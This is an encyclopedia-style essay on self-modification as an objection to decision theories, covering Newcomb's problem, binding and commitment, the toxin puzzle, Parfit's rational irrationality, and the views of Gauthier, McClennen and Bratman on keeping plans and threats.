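# Self-modification as an objection to decision theories: the best policy beforehand and regret afterwards

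## Newcomb's problem and why an agent might want to change how it decides

A decision theory is a general rule for telling which of an agent's available acts is rational, given what she believes and wants. The leading theories agree about nearly every ordinary choice, but they disagree about a small family of puzzles in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. In some of these puzzles, an agent who follows a given theory and knows in advance that she will face the puzzle will want to stop following the theory. She would pay to give up control of her later choice, or to become someone who decides differently. Since the late 1970s philosophers have debated whether that wish counts against the theory.

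Most of the argument relies on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor studied her and forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. Nothing she does now will change the contents. She knows all of this, and she knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that she cares only about money and values every dollar equally.

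### Two ways to value an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. The evidential value of an act a is

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes, U(o) is how much the agent values an outcome, and P(o | a) is its probability given that she does a. One-boxing comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing comes to 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So an EDT agent takes one box, and she would do the same with a far worse predictor. All she needs, by the condition that Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, works with, is that one-boxing make the million more probable than two-boxing does by over a tenth of a percentage point. If the predictor is equally good at spotting both kinds of people, anything above 50.05% accuracy will do. For this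 reason Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, regard problems of this shape as fairly common: employers guess at the trustworthiness of employees, and they guess better than chance.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. It has several formulations. The one below follows Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*:

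U(a) = Σ_K P(K) · Σₒ P(o | a, K) · U(o)

Each K is one complete way that the things outside the agent's influence might be, and P(K) stays the same whichever act she considers. In Newcomb's problem there are two K's, a full box and an empty one. If p is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p, so a CDT agent can choose without knowing p. If she does estimate p, she will think the box is probably empty, since the predictor can follow this reasoning as easily as she can.

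The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Skyrms, shows why someone might ignore a correlation as strong as 99%. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion in the arteries causes people both to love smoking and to die of cancer. Deciding to smoke is therefore evidence of having the lesion. On the simplest version of EDT, an agent abstains for this reason, although abstaining doesn't protect her from anything. A CDT agent smokes and enjoys it. Two-boxers think that giving up $1,000 to "get" a million is the same mistake as abstaining from smoking.

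Philosophers have not settled whether to take one box or both. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing, with the rest uncommitted or rejecting the question. One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that he never had a choice about the million, because the predictor rewards only the irrational and there was no million to be had by the time he chose. But he concluded with regret that one-boxers need not accept this answer, and he called the dispute a standoff. On their conception of rationality, a choice is rational if people can expect in advance that it will be richly rewarded.

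### The same agent before the prediction

The one-boxer has a stronger argument if the agent chooses before the prediction is made, because the CDT agent's own calculations then count against two-boxing. Suppose she hears about the game an hour before the predictor examines her, and somebody offers her a device that will make her take only the opaque box. Switching it on now will affect what the predictor finds, so the prediction is an effect of her act and no longer belongs to K, the part of the world she holds fixed. With the device she expects $990,000. Without it she knows that she will take both boxes and that the predictor will very probably foresee this, so she expects $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the device.

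An hour later, the predictor has made its forecast, and the salesman offers her the same device again. She would now refuse it even as a gift, because it would cost her the $1,000 in the transparent box whatever the other box holds. Her desires and her decision formula are the same as before.

In a review of *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow explains that a CDT agent assesses her future options in the way that an EDT agent would. An hour before she chooses, she treats her two-boxing as an event to forecast and gives full weight to its correlation with an empty box. When she chooses, she sets that correlation aside.

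An agent can also commit herself to one-boxing with a contract, without a perfect device for changing how she decides. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pay $300,000 to sign a contract under which she forfeits $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Once she has signed, two-boxing leaves her $1,000 worse off than one-boxing whatever the opaque box holds, so she will one-box for ordinary causal reasons. A CDT agent signs if the offer comes before the prediction and declines if it comes afterwards. If the predictor is 99% accurate, signing early leaves her with $690,000 on average, compared with $11,000 if she doesn't sign. An EDT agent never signs, because she would one-box anyway.

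A CDT agent can want to commit to one-boxing without wanting to become an EDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering her two commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one to give up smoking in the lesion case, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She "would leap at" the first and scorn the second. Only the first improves her prospects, because what she is like affects the prediction but not whether she has the lesion.

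### Binding, policies and the point of view beforehand

Binding, or commitment, is an act that irrevocably fixes what one will do later, so that no later decision remains. This definition follows Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Schwarz (2022), in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes the agent as turning her future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and decides nothing. The salesman's device binds in this strict sense. The $2,000 contract does not, because it changes the payoffs but leaves the choice open. Schwarz thinks it uncontroversial that an agent who can bind herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so, even though he denies that anybody can rationally decide to one-box.

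A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every situation or observation the agent might meet. In the ordinary Newcomb problem she meets only one situation, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. A policy is ex ante optimal if it is best in expectation when judged from a stated point before the prediction or observation in question. A judgement is ex post if the agent makes it after the predictor has acted or she has observed the relevant fact. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) observe in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that one-boxing is ex ante optimal in Newcomb's problem. CDT therefore falls short of the ex ante standard.

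"The best policy beforehand" has no definite meaning until we specify how long beforehand and how the policy's value is calculated. Cooper and colleagues note that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, the prediction is outside her influence at every later moment of her life, so a causal calculation favours two-boxing at all of them. Meacham makes the same point with a prediction made before the agent's birth. His CDT agent can bind herself whenever she likes and still ends up with $1,000. Cooper and colleagues avoid the difficulty by computing ex ante value evidentially, which favours one-boxing regardless of the date.

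Self-modification binds many later choices rather than just one, because the agent changes how she makes decisions. Humans mostly cannot do this, except by slowly training their character. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, approached the idea through the design of self-modifying machines. He argued that a program with free access to its own source code can easily commit itself, and that one built to two-box would rewrite itself to one-box if it considered in advance that it might face such a predictor.

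If an agent does not know which puzzles lie ahead, a one-boxing disposition could leave her worse off, because it can affect what she receives in problems other than Newcomb's. Schwarz gives an example he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon offers the usual two boxes, having first worked out what the agent would do in the *original* problem, and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she would have taken both there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, so people with a two-boxing disposition leave with $1,001,000 and people with a one-boxing disposition leave with $1,000. The example probably does not show that the two dispositions are equally good overall, since employers who reward trustworthiness seem much more common than demons who punish it. But the value of changing oneself does depend on which situations are likely to arise, and no decision theory can settle that by itself.

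### When both boxes are transparent

So far an EDT agent has had no reason to bind herself, but she does have one if both boxes are transparent. Meacham traces this variant to Allan Gibbard and William Harper; the version here is Gary Drescher's, which Yudkowsky and Soares use. The predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 if she saw both boxes full.

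Suppose the EDT agent sees the million in the second box before she chooses. In the ordinary problem, her choice is evidence about what the box contains, but here she can already see the contents, so her choice gives her no further evidence about them. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains that the observation blocks the path along which her decision carried information about the prediction. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both, as the CDT agent does. The predictor can foresee this, so both agents will nearly always find the second box empty.

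Here a policy has two parts, one for each thing the agent might see. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing a full box, the four policies have these values in advance:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

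EDT and CDT agents both follow the policy in the third row, but before the prediction, both would pay up to $979,010 to bind themselves to the policy in the first row. A CDT agent stops wanting this once the predictor has made its prediction, because binding herself can no longer do any good. An EDT agent wants it until she looks in the box, because learning that she is bound to one-box would still be excellent news about what the box contains.

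An EDT agent can also avoid two-boxing by choosing not to look in the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues consider an ordinary Newcomb problem in which the agent may look inside before choosing. A CDT agent does not care whether she looks, since she will take both boxes regardless. An EDT agent refuses to look because she knows that she would then two-box. Yudkowsky and Soares add that in the transparent case she would pay for a blindfold. EDT agents, like CDT agents, can therefore want to avoid acting on their own later judgement, so a causal decision theorist who finds this embarrassing would not escape the problem by switching to EDT.

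Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), whose followers need neither a device to bind themselves nor a blindfold to keep them from seeing the money. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed, including inside the predictor. She therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. Many people find that choice harder to accept than a wish to bind oneself.

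### Regretting an act and regretting a disposition

A two-boxer who goes home with $1,000 may well regret either her act or her disposition, and the dispute depends on which. She regrets the act if she judges, with later information, that another available act would have been better. She regrets the disposition if she wishes she had been the kind of agent who chooses differently, without thinking the act itself was wrong.

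James Joyce, a defender of CDT, illustrated the difference in 1999 with two characters, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel took the $1,000 and got nothing more, while Irene refused it and got the million. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type who refuses, and Rachel says she does. Irene takes this as an admission that Rachel chose wrongly. Rachel replies that she wishes she had had Irene's options, with a million waiting, but still thinks that one should take the $1,000 whatever type one is.

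Yudkowsky does not accept the distinction in this case. The predictor in his telling responds only to what people choose, not how they reason, so Irene differs from Rachel only in her choice, and Rachel was free to make the same one. "Just do the act you envy," he writes. This is a strong reply if Rachel could have had Irene's options by choosing as Irene chose. Joyce's Rachel denies that she could, because her box was already empty when she reached it and refusing the $1,000 would have left her with nothing.

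Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice if its followers would change how they decide at the first opportunity. Their opponents hold that binding oneself and taking boxes are separate acts with separate effects, so an agent can have every reason to make herself a one-boxer and still have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the causalist position, no good reason to one-box. Regret does not obviously favour either side, because Rachel and Irene could both have foreseen theirs. Rachel knew before choosing that she would probably wish she had been a different sort of person, and Irene knew that, whatever she found inside, she could calculate afterwards that taking both boxes would have paid $1,000 more. The remaining question is when an agent can foresee that she will regret the act itself, and whether foreseeing it gives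 her a reason to do something else.

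## Whether it can be rational to make oneself irrational, 1978 to 1999

One-boxers ask a blunter version of Irene's question to Rachel: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered that the predictor rewards irrationality, and two-boxers still rely on that answer. Lewis quotes it but preferred "pre-rewards", so as not to suggest that anybody's choice causes the money to be there.

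This answer would be decisive if a predictor could do the same to the followers of any theory, since their poverty would then count against no theory. Lewis tested the idea by imagining a predictor who instead leaves the million only for people he predicts will make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Such a game is impossible. If one-boxing were the irrational choice, the predictor would reward it, so one-boxing would make the million nearly certain and would be rational after all. If two-boxing were the irrational choice, it would become rational for the same reason. If the choices were tied, neither would be irrational, so the predictor would never leave the million, and the extra $1,000 for taking both boxes would break the tie.

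The two-boxer's answer is therefore consistent, but it gives a one-boxer no reason to change his mind. She expected the empty box and can still deny that it shows she chose badly. To the one-boxer, the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality assumes that he is wrong. *Richness and rationality*, a later defence of Lewis's verdict, also concludes that the argument from wealth does not help settle the dispute over CDT.

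EDT agents are also open to the taunt in some cases. Lewis's proof requires the agent to believe, as she deliberates, that the prediction is right whichever choice she makes. Once she can see the million, as in the transparent version of the problem, she no longer believes this, and a predictor can make EDT agents foreseeably poor too. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, imagines a two-boxer who measures success by the wealth people create in the long run rather than the wealth they end up with. Two-boxers do well by that measure because they always collect the extra $1,000. But a one-boxer has little reason to adopt it, since it relies on the causal comparison that he rejects.

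If the predictor pays people for being irrational, as the two-boxer says, then she must also accept the odd conclusion that a rational person who hears about the game early enough should want to become irrational. Philosophers examined whether this conclusion makes sense mostly by studying other cases, starting with nuclear deterrence.

### Intending what it would be irrational to do

Gregory Kavka's "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978) considers a case in which the best way to prevent an attack is to sincerely intend to retaliate. The intention will probably work, but if it fails, retaliating will help no one and kill more people. So it seems right to form the intention but wrong to carry it out. David Lewis restated the paradox in "Devil's bargains and the real world" (1984) and stressed how special the case has to be. Bluffing must be useless, no machine can be available to retaliate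 automatically, and retaliation must serve no later purpose, such as protecting a reputation. He thought that the nuclear policy of the United States was nothing like this.

Kavka and Lewis accepted both halves of the paradox. David Gauthier, a philosopher who hoped to derive much of morality from rational self-interest, argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is also rational to do what the policy requires, so anyone who accepts the policy cannot consistently reject the retaliation. Dworkin (1985) argued similarly in *Nuclear Intentions* that if the threat is morally legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate moral justification. Lewis replied that he was passing opposite judgements on two different acts, one performed today and the other tomorrow, and that this was consistent even if the first act might cause the second.

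Lewis assumed in his reply that a person can form the intention. He admitted in a footnote that this is harder than muttering "I shall" in the right tone of voice. The person would have to give themselves some desire to act on the intention, and that desire might make the act rational. Lewis answered that the act would fulfil that one desire without serving the person's desires as a whole.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) illustrates the difficulty. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and the money would be in your account hours before you were due to drink it. You would happily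 suffer a day's illness for a million dollars, so the offer looks easy to accept.

But you know that in the afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind once you have the money, you don't intend to drink. The contract forbids hiring a hitman to kill you if you leave the vial untouched, or a hypnotist to plant the intention. Kavka concluded that people cannot intend things at will, any more than they can believe things at will. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, and here the only reasons are for having the intention. If he is right, someone can know which state of mind would pay her best and still be unable to adopt it by deciding to.

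The toxin puzzle differs from deterrence because the person who wins the million always has to decide that afternoon whether to drink the toxin, whereas a deterrent intention is conditional and nobody has to retaliate when it works. This makes her more like a player of Newcomb's game. Goldstein (2003) pairs the two problems in *Examining boxing and toxin*, arguing that the Newcomb player wants to have a one-boxer's temperament when the predictor looks at her, and then to undergo an unplanned change of temperament in time to take both boxes.

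### Parfit's defence of theories that advise against themselves

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined the same structure in the self-interest theory, on which a person's one ultimate rational aim is that his life go as well as possible for him. The theory also implies that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Parfit calls a person who never does this "never self-denying".

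A person who is never self-denying can end up worse off as a result. Suppose a man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he stops the only other driver. He has no money with him, so he promises a large reward if the driver takes him home. He is also a hopeless liar. Once he is home, paying will be a pure loss to him, and he knows that he never accepts a pure loss, so he knows that he would break the promise. The driver can see this in his face, and the man spends the night in the desert. Parfit says that the man can't decide to keep the promise, even though that decision would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

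Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if, when that person tries to achieve the aims it gives him, those aims are on the whole worse achieved. Parfit sets aside people who merely botch the attempt, such as a thief who keeps getting caught. But the hitchhiker's acts are all the best available to him, and his trouble comes from being the sort of person who always acts that way.

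On Parfit's account the theory still does not fail in its own terms. It gives the hitchhiker the aim of a good life, and being rational is not a separate aim. If he can make himself trustworthy before he drives into the desert, the theory implies that it would be irrational not to. If he doesn't, his night in the desert results from a disposition that, according to the theory, he should have got rid of. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies because he ignored his doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate. The patient's death is no criticism of the doctor. By the same reasoning, a CDT agent who makes herself a one-boxer before the prediction is following CDT when she does so.

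A critic could still find it absurd for a theory of rationality to recommend becoming irrational. Parfit answers with a case he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to shoot the man's children, one by one, unless the man opens his safe and hands over his gold within five minutes. It would be irrational to hand over the gold, because the robber would probably kill the whole family to stop them from identifying his car, but it would also be irrational to refuse, because the robber might shoot a child to prove that he is serious.

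The man drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short while. He is soon reeling about the room and begging the robber to kill the children, because he loves them. Torture is no use either, since he cries out that he is in agony and asks for more. No threat can now make him open the safe, and he is unlikely to note a licence plate in this state, so the robber's best course is to run. Parfit argues that any plausible theory of rationality implies that it was rational to take the drug, even though what the man does under its influence is crazy.

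Parfit concludes from the robbery that it can be irrational to act on a motive even if it is rational to give yourself that motive and would be irrational to get rid of it. While the robber is in the house, it would be irrational for the man to take an antidote, yet his acts are still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour is rational on anyone's view, because it is useful in convincing the robber. Parfit's reply, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), which he finished in 1994, changes the example to meet this objection. The robber now sees the man drink the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and this has no good effect. The revised case seems to me decisive against the inference in its general form. It is less clear what the case proves about promises,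 because the drug prevents the man from deliberating at all, whereas a trustworthy hitchhiker thinks about what to do and then pays.

Another case in *Reasons and Persons* meets this worry. Two people share a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One has a bomb that could destroy the island and has made himself someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work as his slave. The slave can escape by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, but he must first convince himself that ignoring threats is always rational. He does, and it works, because there is no point in threatening such a person. Then the master, in a moment of forgetfulness, threatens to blow them both up unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave acts on his new belief and refuses, and both die. Given the odds, it was rational for him to acquire the belief, but it was irrational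 to refuse the coconut, so a belief about rationality can be false even when it is worth having.

Parfit argues that the self-interest theory does not support a belief by recommending that we hold it. Suppose the theory implies that we should make ourselves believe that it is rational to keep costly promises. If the theory is true, that belief is false, because the theory also implies that keeping such promises is irrational. If the theory is false, its recommendation is no evidence that the belief is true.

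In a world where nobody could deceive anybody, the self-interest theory might imply that everyone should stop believing it. Parfit calls such a theory self-effacing. He grants that we would like the best theory to imply that we should believe it, since otherwise the truth about rationality would be "depressingly convoluted", but he sees no reason to assume that the truth must be simple. If people give up the theory because doing so is good for them, their lives go better, which is the only aim the theory gave them.

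This shows that a theory doesn't refute itself merely by implying that people should abandon it, but not that such a theory is the best available. If a rival theory led to equally sensible choices and never required its followers to abandon it, we might reasonably prefer it. Gauthier tried to supply such a rival.

### Gauthier's changing test

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) Gauthier defended constrained maximisation, the disposition to keep mutually beneficial agreements with people who are disposed to keep theirs, even when one could gain by cheating. He assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often tell what they really intend, so cheats tend to miss out on agreements. On his view a person should choose the dispositions that maximise her expected benefit, and an act is rational if it comes from such a disposition. This inference from disposition to act, which Parfit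 rejects, is central to Gauthier's theory. It implies that the trustworthy hitchhiker, who gets his lift, is rational to pay for it.

The principle also applies to threats. If a disposition to carry out threats was the best one to acquire, it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed, however bad the result for the person who made it. Gauthier at first accepted this. Parfit reports that Gauthier also accepted that the islander should refuse the coconut and be blown up, commenting, "We are unmoved".

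Gauthier later changed his mind. *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week after that. Both men would do better by harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help first only if he believes that the farmer will help in return, and the farmer is a poor liar. But the farmer is selling up after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where nobody will know or care how he behaved. Once his own crops are in, helping his neighbour will take work and gain him nothing. If he chooses each act only by its consequences, he can't sincerely say that he will help, so each man harvests alone.

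Gauthier agrees with Parfit that the self-interest theory is consistent here, but doubts that we need to accept it. As he sees it, Parfit's side treats a good outcome as the aim of deliberation, just as truth is the aim of belief, and then has to admit that pursuing this aim can be a bad idea. Gauthier proposes to judge a way of deliberating by everything that results from using it, including the acts it makes *possible*, such as sincerely promising to help, as well as the acts it selects.

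The test that he derives from this works as follows. A past commitment restricts the agent if she could not have made it sincerely while intending to do some of the things she might now do. When she finds herself restricted, she makes two estimates:

- E₁ is how well she expects her life to go if she now does the best thing that is compatible with the commitment.
- E₂ is how well she would expect it to have gone if she had never made any commitment of that sort.

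If E₁ is at least as great as E₂, she keeps the commitment. If E₁ is smaller, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and she does whatever is best for her from now on. E₂ is a benchmark for judging whether committing herself has been worthwhile, not the value of any option she still has.

The farmer passes the test easily. He does better by sharing both harvests than by harvesting alone, so he should go and help, although staying at home would now be better still. The commitment need not be the best he could have made. A buyer who promises $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50 should still pay the $100 if the object is worth that much to her, since otherwise sellers would have no reason to trust anyone who might later decide that she had offered too much. But someone who thoughtlessly promises to meet a friend, then remembers he needs the time to prepare for an important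 interview, may break the promise.

In the toxin puzzle the test requires drinking, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier adds an argument for people who find this mad. Suppose the billionaire would accept it as proof of your intention if you spent the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that will release the toxin in the morning. Doing this for a million dollars would be well worth it, and Gauthier says it is surely better to make up your mind to drink and sleep in your own bed. This shows that the intention would be valuable, which Kavka never denied. It doesn't show that drinking is rational, because the person on the couch has no decision left to make in the morning. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, also denies that the act is rational because the intention is.

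The result is different for threats. The farmer and his neighbour also share the upkeep of a lane. The neighbour proposes to stop contributing, since the farmer would have to maintain most of the lane for his own use anyway. The farmer threatens to let the whole lane fall into disrepair if he does, but the neighbour still stops. If the farmer carries out the threat, he has no usable lane (E₁). If he had never made it, he would be maintaining the lane by himself (E₂), which he prefers. Since E₁ is smaller than E₂, he should back down. Because he can foresee this, he can't sincerely make the threat.

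According to Gauthier, the cases differ in whether the assurance or threat has worked by the time the farmer has to decide whether to act on it. The farmer whose neighbour has helped him has got what he wanted from his assurance. The farmer whose threat has failed has learned that making it was a mistake, however sensible it looked, and he would be ignoring this if he carried it out. Gauthier withdrew his earlier defence of deterrence on this ground and called the result "personally somewhat embarrassing".

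The revised test also has an awkward result when an assurance is risky. Suppose that a shared harvest will be worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Giving an assurance is then worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him in advance, so he wants to give one. But if his luck is bad, keeping it would leave him with 0 instead of 5, and under the test he need not keep it. He can therefore sincerely offer only to help *if things turn out well*. That offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who gets 9 by harvesting alone, so he declines and both men lose a deal they would have wanted.

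Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to policies of making and keeping commitments, comparing the agent's life under the policy with her life without it. If the farmer faces ten deals like this one and is lucky in eight, always keeping his word brings him 64, against 50 for always working alone, so he comes out ahead even though he keeps his word in the unlucky years. Similarly, a firm can have good reason to take a loss to punish a rival's price cut, because its policy of retaliating has been profitable overall.

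No policy can cover what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would, if carried out, wipe out everything gained by following the policy. A rational agent cannot make such a threat sincerely, even when making it would be her best hope. Gauthier concludes, "alas", that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will look best from every point in time. This is a large concession, because a follower of his theory who could save herself only by an apocalyptic threat would have reason to buy a machine that carries it out automatically. Followers of the theory thus have fewer reasons to bind themselves, but they still have some.

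Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) offers a simpler rule. A resolute chooser works out which plan is best at the start and then carries it out because it is her plan, even at points where she would otherwise prefer to do something else. She may reconsider if something happens that she did not allow for. But she allowed for the possibility that her threat might fail, so its failure gives her no reason to stop. Taken without further qualification, the rule gives the verdicts in the last row:

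| View | Return the neighbour's help? | Carry out a one-off threat that has failed? | Drink the toxin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest theory | No | No | No |
| Constrained maximisation (1986) | Yes | Yes, if the disposition was the best to acquire | Yes |
| The revised test (1994) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resolute choice | Yes | Yes, if the plan was best in advance | Yes |

Resolute choice is closest to the ex ante standard, since the agent never asks whether the plan still looks good. It therefore requires her to carry out an apocalyptic threat if the odds favoured making it. Gauthier's objection to his own earlier view also applies here, because she would be persisting in a course she now knows is leading her to disaster, for the sake of an expectation she knows was mistaken.

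Parfit argued that Gauthier had not retreated far enough. Suppose the islander's habit of ignoring threats saved his life last year by keeping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. He now faces the threat over the coconut, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives in. If he refuses, he dies, but he has still lived a year longer than he would have without the habit. A rule that compares his life with the habit to his life without it therefore implies that he should refuse and die. Parfit was objecting to a version of the view that Gauthier had stated elsewhere, but the estimates E₁ and E₂ give the same result. It is hard to see why a policy's past benefits, which can justify having adopted it, should also be a reason to die for it.

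Gauthier could reply that only acts compatible with the policy count as rational now. That reply depends on his reason for adopting this standard, which seems to be mainly that people who accept it do better. Parfit says this is the wrong kind of reason, because a demon might reward people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent's name is Bertie and he is wearing a pink bow tie, and the belief would still be false. Gauthier himself allowed that a demon could make us better off holding false beliefs about rationality. Parfit also points out that the self-interest theory agrees with Gauthier about which dispositions to acquire, and that the two disagree only over what to call the acts that follow.

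### Bratman and regret at the end of a plan

Michael Bratman looked for a position between reconsidering every plan and sticking to plans regardless. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) starts from the reasons people have for planning at all. We have too little time and attention to keep deciding everything afresh, and we can't coordinate with others, or with ourselves, unless we can predict what we will do. These reasons give plans some authority over later choices, but they don't yet settle how much.

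Holton's *Strength of Will* (2009) describes the problem Bratman was trying to solve. Bratman's linking principle says that it seems wrong to form an intention if you believe now that you ought rationally to drop it when the time comes. If what you ought to do then depends on your preferences at that time, a smoker who knows she will want a cigarette this evening can't rationally resolve to go without one. If it depends instead on her preferences when she made the resolution, she can, but then in the evening she behaves like a machine locked into a programme. This second view is close to McClennen's resolute choice.

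Bratman adds that it is rational to stick with a plan against a present preference only if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad you had stuck with it and would regret having abandoned it. The smoker meets this condition. Tomorrow she will be pleased if she held out and sorry if she gave in, and she can foresee this tonight. The condition lets her discount her passing craving while acknowledging it.

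Holton and Hinchman both think the condition needs repair. Holton describes Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and promises himself to whichever of them he is with, until neither woman can trust him. It would plainly be rational for him to choose one and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he will not regret abandoning either commitment, and if he is discontented, he will not be glad to have kept one. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that the regret that matters is the narrower kind an agent feels when she looks back and wonders how she could have trusted her earlier intention.

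In the toxin puzzle the condition gives the opposite answer to Gauthier's. By the afternoon the million is already in the bank, so drinking the toxin would bring only a day of sickness, and someone who poured it away would have nothing to regret. It is therefore not rational to drink, and by the linking principle anyone who sees this in advance can't rationally intend to. The same is true of the lane, since the farmer would have no cause to be glad that he had let it go to ruin. More surprisingly, it is also true of the harvest. A farmer who cares only about how his own life goes, and who is now in Florida after leaving his neighbour to work alone, would not wish that he had stayed to help. Nor does the condition help a CDT agent who merely resolves, before the prediction, to take one box. If she breaks the resolution, she will judge afterwards that doing so made her $1,000 better off.

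## Whether lacking a means of commitment excuses a theory, 1982 to 2010

In 1982 Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, so we can apply any theory to that choice and see which theory it recommends. He called a sequence of decision problems a "world". In a passage that Meacham quotes, he observed that a theory may recommend itself for some worlds and a conflicting rule for others. For example, if a world consists of a single ordinary bet, CDT ranks following CDT as highly as any other way of behaving. But if the world consists of one Newcomb problem, and the agent considers it before the prediction is made, CDT recommends that she adopt a rule of taking one box.

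She can't take this advice merely by resolving to one-box, because she would change her mind at the boxes. If she has no means of commitment, a defender of CDT can say that she is unlucky and that nothing is wrong with her theory.

Burgess, in *The Newcomb problem* (2004), divides the problem into two stages. Until the predictor has gathered the information it will use, the agent can influence whether the million goes into the box, so she should commit herself to one-boxing. In the second stage she should take both boxes. Burgess thinks the usual case for one-boxing relies on evidence she doesn't have. The expected payoff of $990,000 is calculated as if she has learned that she takes one box, which she has not learned while she is deliberating. On whatever evidence she does have, two-boxing has the better expected result. He returns to this complaint in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional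 evidence* (2012).

This advice helps only someone who hears about the game early and can commit herself. On this view, someone who first hears about it in the second stage, or who has no means of commitment, is right to take both boxes, though she will probably be poor.

### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, argue that people who do badly because they can't commit in advance are unfortunate and have made no mistake. In their main example, which doesn't involve a predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in a short time. Eve eats whatever she takes and suffers no penalty unless she takes infinitely many pieces, in which case she has to leave the Garden of Eden.

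Meacham adds numbers. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is a quarter and is worth 1/4, and so on, so piece n is worth 1/2ⁿ. Leaving the Garden costs her 10. She believes that her choice about one piece neither affects her choices about the others nor gives her any evidence about them. If S is the total value of all the other pieces she will take, her results are as follows:

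| | She takes finitely many other pieces | She takes infinitely many other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Take piece n | S + 1/2ⁿ | S + 1/2ⁿ − 10 |
| Refuse piece n | S | S − 10 |

Taking the piece is better by 1/2ⁿ in both columns, so under both CDT and EDT she should take it. The same is true of every piece, so she takes the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She knows before the first offer that this will happen, and that stopping after a hundred pieces would instead give her 1 − 1/2¹⁰⁰, which is almost 1.

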